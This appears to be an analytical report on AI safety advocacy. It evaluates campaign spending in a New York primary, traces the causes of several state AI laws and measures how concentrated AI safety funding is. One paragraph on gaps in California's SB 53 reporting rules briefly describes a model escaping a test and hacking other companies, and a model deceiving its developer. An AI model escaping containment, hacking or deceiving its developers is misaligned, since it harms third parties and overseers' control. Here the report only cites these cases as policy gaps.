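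The calculation also leaves out who would hold the seat if Bores lost. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. If Lasher does half as much for AI safety in Congress as Bores would have done, a Bores victory was worth half of Neyman's estimate. Neyman already considered Lasher the favourite in October 2025 and could have made this adjustment then.

Political donations can hurt the donor's job prospects. Campaign donations are public, and Neyman suspected that the administration then in office was already refusing some jobs to people who had given to its opponents. Neyman thought a small gift of about $250 was not worth this risk for most AI safety and policy researchers who had not recently donated to Democrats. Gifts to research charities rarely carry this risk.

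### Why $15 million did not buy 70 points

Money given in 2026 no longer earned the bonus for early donations, so Neyman's price rose to about $208,000 per point ($187,500 ÷ 0.9). At that price, the $15 million in Stan's account would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 72 points, from 20% to 92%. Neyman considered super PAC money only about a quarter as useful as early donations, partly because super PACs can't coordinate with the candidate. Even at $340,000 per point, $15 million would have added 44 points. Leading the Future's $8.16 million would have cancelled about 24 of those points if its attacks worked equally well.

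The 72-point figure is wrong because it assumes that every extra vote costs the same and helps as much as the first. The first 1,000 extra votes change the result only if Bores would otherwise have lost by fewer than 1,000. The next 1,000 matter only if he would have lost by between 1,000 and 2,000, and very large defeats are less likely than moderate ones. Each vote also costs more than the last, because the most easily persuaded voters change their minds first. At $300 each, $15 million would buy 50,000 votes, more than half of the expected turnout. Yet Bores lost by only about 3,600 votes, a gap that $1.1 million would have closed at that price.

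The defeat doesn't refute the forecast, since a candidate with a 20% chance loses four times out of five. Neyman's method can still be reasonable for a person who gives $3,500, but a donor with millions has to estimate how many votes the whole sum could win and how opponents and allies would respond to it. Such a donor should also compare the donation with other uses of the money. For example, $15 million would pay for about 100 years of work by mid-level Horizon fellows, at $150,000 a year.

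### Deterrence or backfire

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. If he lost, other legislators might avoid sponsoring AI laws because they believed the group's money had ended his campaign, even if it hadn't. Fairshake set a precedent in 2024 when it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who then lost a Senate primary. In April 2026 Neyman wrote that friends working on AI policy in Washington thought the strategy was succeeding. This evidence is second-hand, but these people talk to the offices that Leading the Future hoped to frighten.

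Others think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin argued that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks gave Bores national news coverage that a state legislator rarely gets and drew Public First's money into the race. Neyman also believed that the attacks had raised Bores's chances, and increased the forecast from 20% to 30% by April.

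Calvin's argument has weaknesses. Encode campaigns for the kind of law that Leading the Future opposes, and early polls reveal little about a candidate whom few voters know. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the backlash rather than ordinary campaigning. Still, Leading the Future did not celebrate the result when Axios asked about it. Co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

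The attacks could have frightened other politicians even if they helped Bores with voters. A legislator may see that Bores came close to winning and still want to avoid $8 million of hostile advertising. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, did not back down. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency, and he criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate. Axios reports that he won and plans to continue working on AI policy. Researchers could test for deterrence more broadly by comparing the number of state legislators who sponsor AI safety bills in 2027 with the number who did before the Bores race. If legislators with competitive primaries stop sponsoring these bills while those in safe seats continue, deterrence is the likely reason.

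### The November results and misleading win rates

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Its super PACs spent nearly half of that, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network also lost.

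Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway. These defeats therefore don't show that AI money repels voters. Voters expressed their views on AI most clearly that night in local ballot measures, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41. But people who oppose data centres near their homes mainly worry about the environment and their quality of life, according to a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, so safety advocates can't assume that these voters also want rules against catastrophic risk.

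Super PACs can make their results look much better by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Independent analysts rate each race before the election. White treats races rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive and those rated "likely" or "solid" as having a clear favourite (*Election results*, Tech Influence Watch). White (2026) applied this distinction to Fairshake's claim that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

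| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Backed the winner | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All races, as Fairshake counted them | 86 of 93 | 92% |

About half of the $154.5 million from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, went to candidates who lost. White found the same pattern in AI money, where the super PACs' winning candidates would have won anyway and most of the money in competitive races backed losers. By late October, the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge. Most of the rest went to primaries, and Leading the Future's remaining general election spending went mostly to safe seats.

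Gottheimer's race shows how little a victory can mean. Public First Action praised him in its advertising, and Leading the Future endorsed him. He then won a seat that analysts had rated solidly Democratic. Both networks could count his win as a victory, although they disagree about preemption and how strictly to regulate AI.

Spending in safe seats may still buy influence. The experiment in which congressional offices gave donors more meetings suggests that lawmakers may also listen to a group that helped with their campaigns. That influence would show up in meetings, amendments and votes after January 2027, not in a win rate. Sam Altman seems to doubt that the approach is working even in this sense. In October he said AI money in politics clearly was not working, although OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's main donors.

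### What research says about campaign spending

Experiments support the networks' decision to concentrate on primaries. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mailed, phoned or visited randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted. In general elections, the best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before people voted.

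The same review found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't just choose their usual party. Neyman similarly guessed that one extra vote would cost about $2,500 in a close general election, more than eight times as much as in the Bores primary. If persuasion has close to no effect in general elections, even that estimate is too low. The $4.8 million spent in South Carolina was therefore a poor bet from the start.

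Money could still affect elections despite the review's findings. Few of the experiments tested television, where large campaigns spend much of their budget. They also measured only persuasion, and a campaign can gain by getting its existing supporters to vote. Finally, an average effect near zero doesn't rule out an effect of half a point, which would decide a very close race. But these possibilities are a better argument for small, well-chosen spending in close contests than for a large, late purchase of advertising.

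Comparing winners' budgets with losers' budgets makes campaign spending look much more effective than it is, because donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt 1994) addresses this problem by studying US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' personal appeal stayed roughly the same between races while their budgets changed. In these races, spending by either candidate had only a very small effect on the vote.

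Neither study measures what a vote costs in a Democratic primary when two AI networks are advertising against each other. Public First could find out in its next primary by sending mail to randomly selected precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, and comparing its candidate's share there with the share elsewhere. Precinct results are public, so the campaign would only have to leave some precincts out of the mailing. Even a rough answer would be better than Neyman's $300 figure, and donors could use it to decide whether the next $15 million should go to a campaign.

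## Judging whether advocacy changed a law

A governor signs or vetoes a particular bill only once, so evaluators have no comparison group like the one they get when a campaign mails some precincts and skips others. Experiments on lobbying estimate an average effect across many legislators, and can't show why one bill became law and another didn't. To explain a single outcome, evaluators use process tracing, which tests rival explanations against the detailed record of the case.

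### How process tracing works

An evaluator first states exactly what happened, because the reasons a law exists may differ from the reasons for its contents. The evaluator then lists the possible causes, which for an AI law usually include pressure from advocates, the legislator's own priorities, company interests, safety incidents and public opinion. Several may have contributed. For each cause, the evaluator works out what dates, drafts, meetings or wording to expect if it played a part. The most useful evidence is what would be expected from only one of the causes.

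Evaluators use the term "hoop test" for a prediction that must hold if a claim is true. For example, a group that caused a clause must have asked for it before it appeared in the bill. Failing this test nearly rules the group out, but passing it proves little, since many others may have asked for the same thing. A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would nearly prove the group's influence, such as a dated memo whose unusual wording later appears in the bill. Not finding such a memo means little, because most lobbying leaves no such trace.

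The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the group mattered.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the group mattered | Chance of finding it if the group didn't | New estimate if found | New estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group asked for the clause first (hoop test) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A memo with matching wording (smoking-gun test) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

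Evaluators rarely find evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the rest, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Officials' own accounts are of limited help because some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders, as Hopkins points out in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*. A group may therefore have influenced a law even if no official credits it.

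### SB 1047 and its veto

Under SB 1047, developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill with three outside groups, known in California as sponsors: the advocacy arm of CAIS, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had given CAIS millions of dollars, though this doesn't show that the grants paid for the lobbying.

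Wiener's own priorities are hard to separate from the sponsors' influence. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that relies partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, recounts that Wiener went to gatherings about AI in San Francisco and took a conversation about AI risk to heart. It also credits the sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. The best evidence for this is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that the post traces to Economic Security Project Action. Concern about AI risk can't explain why the cluster was in the bill, since it does little to prevent a catastrophe, but a deal with that sponsor can.

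The clearest evidence of outside influence concerns a company, Anthropic, which wrote to the legislature on 23 July 2024 listing the changes it wanted before it would support the bill (Anthropic, 2024). Wiener announced amendments 23 days later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the CAIS advocacy arm, summarises them.

| Anthropic's request | Among the amendments? |
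|---|---|
| Abolish a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though a supervisory board stayed and grew from five members to nine |
| Stop the state from penalising weak safety plans before any harm | Mostly, with penalties only for actual harm or an imminent risk |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing | Yes |
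| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | No |

Startups and open-source developers had asked for some of the same things, so the match alone isn't conclusive. But according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said publicly that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic. Together, the dated list, the matching changes and his acknowledgement nearly prove that Anthropic shaped the text. Anthropic argued that safety practices were too new for the state to dictate. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, the change to enforcement greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public.

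The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. If this was his main reason, we would expect him to have held out for a broader law. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and places most of its duties on the richest companies. The stated reason therefore fails a hoop test, although Newsom may have minded the narrow coverage less in a milder law. He also wrote in the message that he wanted rules based on evidence, which fits his later conduct better because he signed SB 53 after a group of experts had reported.

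Lobbying is a plausible rival explanation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on this bill and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist. CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047* reports that observers considered the lobbying and the opposition from members of Congress key factors. Still, Newsom had long been friendly to the technology industry and might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying. His correspondence and meeting records from that September might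 help separate the two explanations.

Public opinion didn't decide the outcome. Fortune (2024) cited a poll showing nearly 80% support for the bill. Another poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, found 62% in favour and 25% against.

### SB 53, a weaker bill that passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow it. In his veto message, Newsom acknowledged that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. Without that bill, he would have had less reason to convene the experts. The failed 2024 campaign therefore probably contributed to the 2025 law, which an evaluator would have missed by looking only at events up to the veto.

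Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, sponsored the new bill. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) later called the law the result of "a multi-year campaign of advocacy" by Wiener and the sponsors. They pass the hoop test, since they had worked on the subject long before Newsom's experts did. But Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 and gave technical help, and Newsom may have wanted a mild AI law to sign after vetoing a stronger one.

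Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while other trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Their influence on the text is unusually well documented. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed cuts that Wiener had made "to address opposition concerns":

- The bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030.
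- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The strictest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

SB 53 was a win for advocates, but pressure from the other side also kept some provisions out of it. Some of that pressure may have come from election money. Leading the Future and a similar committee funded by Meta had launched shortly before Wiener made the cuts, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The timing suggests a link, but trade groups had been demanding such changes anyway.

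Safety incidents explain the final text poorly. The cuts to the bill appeared on 5 September 2025, soon after chatbot-linked suicides were reported in late August. If public alarm over those suicides had driven the bill, legislators would probably have strengthened it.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of its text with California's law and reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after a compromise, and the agreed amendments became law in March 2026.

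| | Legislature's bill | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above a computing cost | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
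| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |

Bores and Gounardes also won a new state office to oversee AI developers and a requirement for more detailed safety plans, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). This is good evidence that the two sponsors mattered, but much weaker evidence that outside advocates and their donors did, because a legislator who cares about a bill will defend it without being paid or pressed.

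The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, but that doesn't prove lobbying caused them. Hochul negotiates amendments to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. She objected in her official explanation that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection could justify clearer definitions, but not a tenfold cut in penalties. Either company pressure or a wish to match California's rules would explain the cut, and the two are hard to separate because companies were also asking for uniform rules.

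SB 53 also gave Hochul a weaker law to use as the starting point for negotiations in New York, which its supporters probably did not intend. The 15-day deadline that Anthropic had requested in 2024 appeared in SB 53 and then in Hochul's proposal, before New York's legislators restored the 72-hour deadline. But without a California model, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act.

### Illinois's SB 315

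Illinois adopted the independent audits that California had dropped. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have their safety practices audited every year, starting in 2028. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the bill passed with broad support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 with lawmakers and advocates present.

Supporters would probably attend such a ceremony whether or not their work had made a difference, although advocates often treat their presence as evidence that they caused the law. To credit a group with the audits, an evaluator would need to find that the group had proposed them before they appeared in a draft, and that legislators would otherwise have left them out. Lobbying reports and successive drafts would also help show who paid for the campaign and what companies tried to change.

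One rival explanation is that Illinois had less to lose if AI companies left. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a threat to leave carries more weight there. If this explanation is right, states with fewer AI companies should pass stronger laws. Illinois fits that pattern, but New York fits it less well, since Hochul removed the strongest parts of the RAISE Act. Illinois legislators could also copy much of the California and New York laws, which made their work easier whether or not advocates pressed them.

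### The fights over federal preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had child safety campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final effort to remove it, wanted to protect children and performers.

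The ban had so many opponents that it would probably have failed even without AI safety groups, but it might have survived if the whole coalition had stayed silent. Each member therefore has only a weak claim to credit, although the coalition has a strong one. If ten groups each told their donors that they had stopped the ban, donors would count the same victory ten times.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, and has opposed every federal preemption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

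In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered the House a 269-page compromise draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required four frontier developers to be audited twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

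Congress has still not passed a preemption law. Most bills fail whatever advocates do, so this is weak evidence that any one group had influence. It is also not clearly a victory for safety, since the June draft would have required more frequent audits than any state had. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' November victory, but thinks that victory could lead to a federal standard. Safety groups may then have to decide which state protections they would give up for a strong national law.

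### What the laws have changed so far

A group that caused a law to pass has reduced risk only if the law makes companies act more safely. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it mostly requires what the leading companies had already promised to do. Anthropic wrote in its July 2024 letter that most frontier developers already had safety plans and that 16 companies had agreed to publish theirs. *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as turning such voluntary commitments into law.

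The law does make those promises harder to abandon. A company that drops its plan, or lies about following it, now risks a penalty, and the law protects safety employees who report a serious danger. These effects are valuable if competition would otherwise have led companies to weaken their plans. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with full duties, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

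The reporting rules also have a large gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model escapes a test and hacks other companies, as in the Hugging Face incident. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

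Some evidence will come from California's emergency services office, which must publish its first summary of incident reports by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. A better test would compare each company's safety plan, spending on testing and release decisions before and after January 2026. If companies that had published no safety plan began publishing one, or if a company delayed a model because its published plan required the delay, the law probably changed their conduct. No such study has yet shown that any of these laws made a company act more safely.

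A donor should therefore estimate separately how much advocates raised the chance of a law passing and how much risk the law removes. If advocates raised the chance from 40% to 60%, they deserve credit for a fifth of the risk reduction. That credit is close to zero if the law only requires what companies would have done anyway.

| Outcome | Best evidence of advocates' influence | Main rival explanation | Strength of the case |
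|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature passes SB 1047 | Sponsors supplied much of the content, including CalCompute | Wiener's own interest in AI | Strong |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Opponents lobbied heavily beforehand | Newsom's sympathy for the industry | Moderate, for the opponents |
| SB 53 becomes law | The SB 1047 campaign helped prompt the expert report behind it | Newsom's wish for a mild law, and Anthropic's support | Moderate for supporters, and strong for the opponents who weakened it |
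| RAISE Act becomes law | Its sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline | Bores's and Gounardes's own priorities | Strong for the two legislators, weak for outside groups |
| SB 315 becomes law | It includes the audits that advocates lost in California | Legislators' priorities and fewer local AI companies | Weak so far |
| Senate removes the ten-year ban | A broad coalition opposed it | State officials defending their own powers | Strong for the coalition, weak for AI safety groups alone |
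| June 2026 preemption draft stalls | Unions, consumer advocates and a safety group objected | Most bills fail, and House Democrats rejected it at once | Weak |

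## Measuring how concentrated the funding and influence are

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a total of $1.7 million for Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the advocacy arm of CAIS, each of which sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. Tallinn was then SFF's only funder. A legislator who hears from all three groups may not realise that they share a donor, though the shared funding doesn't show that Tallinn directed their lobbying. To measure how far the whole field depends on a few people, an analyst has to find out who supplies the money, who allocates it and who works with whom.

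### Calculating the index

The Herfindahl index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share of the total. It is 5,000 for two equal funders (50² + 50²) and 1,000 for ten. The table applies the index to the 13 funders in the November 2026 edition of Manifund's digest, including Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

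| Funder | 2025 giving | Share | Share squared | Expected 2026 giving | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72.2% | 5,218 | $1,000m | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | 0 | $250m | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview | $60m | 10.6% | 112 | $200m | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5.3% | 28 | $100m | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis | No figure | – | – | $100m | 5.4% | 29 |
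| SFF | $35m | 6.2% | 38 | $64m | 3.5% | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | 0 | $45m | 2.4% | 6 |
| AISTOF | $15m | 2.6% | 7 | $40m | 2.2% | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 1.8% | 3 | $20m | 1.1% | 1 |
| Four smaller funders, squared separately | $7.2m | 1.3% | 1 | $33m | 1.8% | 1 |
| **Total** | **$566.2m** | | **5,408** | **$1,852m** | | **3,297** |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. The field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and should have about 3.0 in 2026. When the US Justice Department reviews company mergers, it treats a market as highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800, and the field's index is far above that in both years. But that threshold is meant for companies that compete for customers, so it is only a rough guide to philanthropy.

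Coefficient's share accounts for 96% of the 2025 index and 88% of the 2026 index, so the result depends mostly on how analysts count Coefficient's money and how much other money they include in the total.

### How the choices change the answer

The next table recalculates the index under different assumptions.

| What the analyst counts | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 5,408 |
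| 2025, using Coefficient's own total of $351 million | 69% | 5,006 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 3,297 |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation funds no AI safety work and Longview only repeats its 2025 giving | 68% | 4,828 |
| 2025 and 2026 together | 58% | 3,691 |
| 2026, plus an invented $1 billion split equally among ten governments and companies | 35% | 1,513 |
| 2026 by original donor, if Moskovitz and Tuna supply all of Coefficient's money | 56% | 3,490 |
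| 2026 by original donor, if many small donors supply a fifth of Coefficient's money | 45% | 2,400 |

The fall in concentration between 2025 and 2026 is less certain than it looks. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient covers a wider range of grants than its 2026 figure, which matches Coefficient's own forecast. Using Coefficient's own figure for 2025 too makes the comparison fairer and lowers that year's concentration to 69%.

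The 2026 column also consists largely of forecasts. If, pessimistically, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety and Longview gave the same as in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68%, almost exactly its starting level. Most of the fall in its share therefore depends on two forecasts that nobody can yet check.

Missing entries make the field look more concentrated than it is. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it distributed $20 million of that in 2025, the index for that year would be about 5,060. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025, and foundations that mainly work on other subjects. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 for meetings on AI risk between leading scientists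 from different countries. Many grants of this size could add up to a noticeable sum.

Some money appears twice. AISTOF made $2.77 million of grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, about 39% of everything Manifund distributed in that time, and both organisations count it. BlueDot's grants include money that Coefficient has already counted. Removing BlueDot and Manifund would raise the 2026 index by only about 70 points because their rows are so small. Double counting would affect the index much more if it involved Longview or the OpenAI Foundation.

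The period measured matters because a large multi-year commitment can make one year look unusual. Coefficient promised Redwood Research and Epoch AI at least $138 million, but only about $58 million of that is for the first year if it pays in equal yearly instalments. Payments, or an average over several years, are a better measure of what grantees can spend than one year's commitments.

Including governments and companies could change the conclusion. The invented $1 billion in the table brings the index below the merger threshold, though Coefficient is still by far the largest funder. A real estimate would have to include what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams, which Manifund's table doesn't cover, and split mixed funds such as the Alignment Project by contributor. OpenAI supplies £5.6 million (21%) of that fund, according to UK AISI. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences also contribute,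 so adding the whole fund to Manifund's table would count their money twice.

Which organizations to count depends on the question. A researcher seeking a grant outside government and industry should look only at philanthropy. Someone studying influence over AI policy should also include companies and political groups, including opponents of regulation such as Leading the Future. That group has raised more than most funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

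### Tracing money to its original donors

A list of intermediaries shows who chooses the grants but can hide who pays for them. Moskovitz, for example, supplies 46% of the money for SFF's 2026 main round, although SFF looks like an alternative to Coefficient. If he and Tuna supply all of Coefficient's money, his $29 million for SFF and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons bring their total to $1,034 million, or 56% of expected giving in 2026.

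This is only two percentage points above Coefficient's share because Coefficient is so large. The effect is greater for an applicant who wants a donor independent of Coefficient. Of the $109 million that SFF and Lightcone Commons expect to distribute, about $34 million, or 31%, comes from Moskovitz. The applicant still gets different evaluators, so counting intermediaries is the better way to find out how many separate judgements a proposal can receive.

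Tracing money to its original donors can also lower the largest share, because Moskovitz and Tuna don't supply all of Coefficient Giving's funds. In 2025, Coefficient directed just over $1 billion to all causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If other donors also supplied a fifth of its AI grants in 2026, the couple's share of AI safety philanthropy would fall to 45%.

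Coefficient does not say how much of the outside money went to AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS that partners had helped expand Coefficient's efforts against lead poisoning, so some of the money paid for other work. The couple's share in 2026 is therefore probably between 45% and 56%, if Manifund's forecasts are right. Coefficient could settle the question by publishing how much outside money each of its funds receives each year, without naming any donor.

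Donations through Lightcone Commons are harder to trace. Its launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, listed donors who planned to give about $24 million in total, two of them anonymous. The platform now expects to distribute about $45 million but no longer publishes most donors' amounts. Even if the listed donors all gave what they had planned, outsiders couldn't identify the source of the other $21 million.

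### How much each grantee depends on one funder

The index describes the field as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much any one organisation depends on its largest funder. Suppose one donor supplies 70% of the money in a field of equally large groups. Every group might get 70% of its budget from that donor, or 70% of the groups might get their whole budget from the donor and the rest nothing. The index is the same in both cases, but if the donor left, every group would have to shrink in the first case and most would close in the second.

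An analyst can measure this dependence by dividing the largest funder's payments in a year by the grantee's total income that year. Public data may allow only a rough estimate. For example, BlueDot's $25.6 million grant from Coefficient is 36% of the $71 million it has raised in total. The true share is probably higher, because Coefficient gave BlueDot another grant when it handed over its career programme, and nobody has published the amount.

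SFF's matching pledges can reduce dependence, but the effect varies with the matching rate each grantee chooses. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, chose 25 cents from Tallinn for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. Tallinn would have supplied 20% of the combined sum. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three dollars for each outside dollar, which would make his share 75%. A low rate gives a grantee more reason to find other donors, but if the outside money comes from Coefficient, the grantee may depend on Coefficient instead.

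### People with several roles

Two funds with different donors may still make similar decisions if the same people advise both, and several people have roles at more than one funder. An analyst can measure this overlap by listing everyone who helps allocate money at each organisation, then counting the pairs of organisations that share at least one person.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Caleb Parikh | Managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, adviser to the Transformative AI Fund and evaluator for Lightcone Commons |
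| Lowe Lundin | Head of the Transformative AI Fund and evaluator for Lightcone Commons |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Evaluator for SFF and Lightcone Commons |
| Nate Soares | Evaluator for SFF in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons, and president of MIRI |
| JueYan Zhang | Head of AISTOF and member of an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences |

These people connect six funders. Of the 15 possible pairs of funders, five (a third) have someone in common, and three of those five include Lightcone Commons. That fraction can't be applied to the whole field, because the table includes only funders with known overlaps. The count could also be too low, since two of SFF's twelve evaluators in 2026 were anonymous.

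A person shared between organizations doesn't always have much influence, since one evaluator at SFF or Lightcone Commons may direct millions of dollars and another very little. A better measure would weight each link by the money that person directs, but SFF publishes totals by track, not by evaluator.

Overlapping roles do not prove favouritism. In 2025, two of the six evaluators on SFF's main track were Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, but almost all the money recommended for MIRI came from the freedom track, where neither was an evaluator. This would be consistent with a rule that evaluators recuse themselves when their own organisation applies. Funders could make this much easier to check by publishing recusals next to each grant.

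### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship can show whether ideas circulate widely or stay within separate groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to study the split between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as discrimination.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. Only 9.5% were mixed. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written a paper together.

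In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, compared with about 50% expected if two fields of equal size mixed at random. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

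The study is good evidence that the two fields collaborate less than they could, but weaker evidence that only a few people connect them. With random labels, the best-connected 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of their importance comes from the network's overall structure. The distance between the fields is also modest. Two ethics researchers were less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0%) than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. By seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

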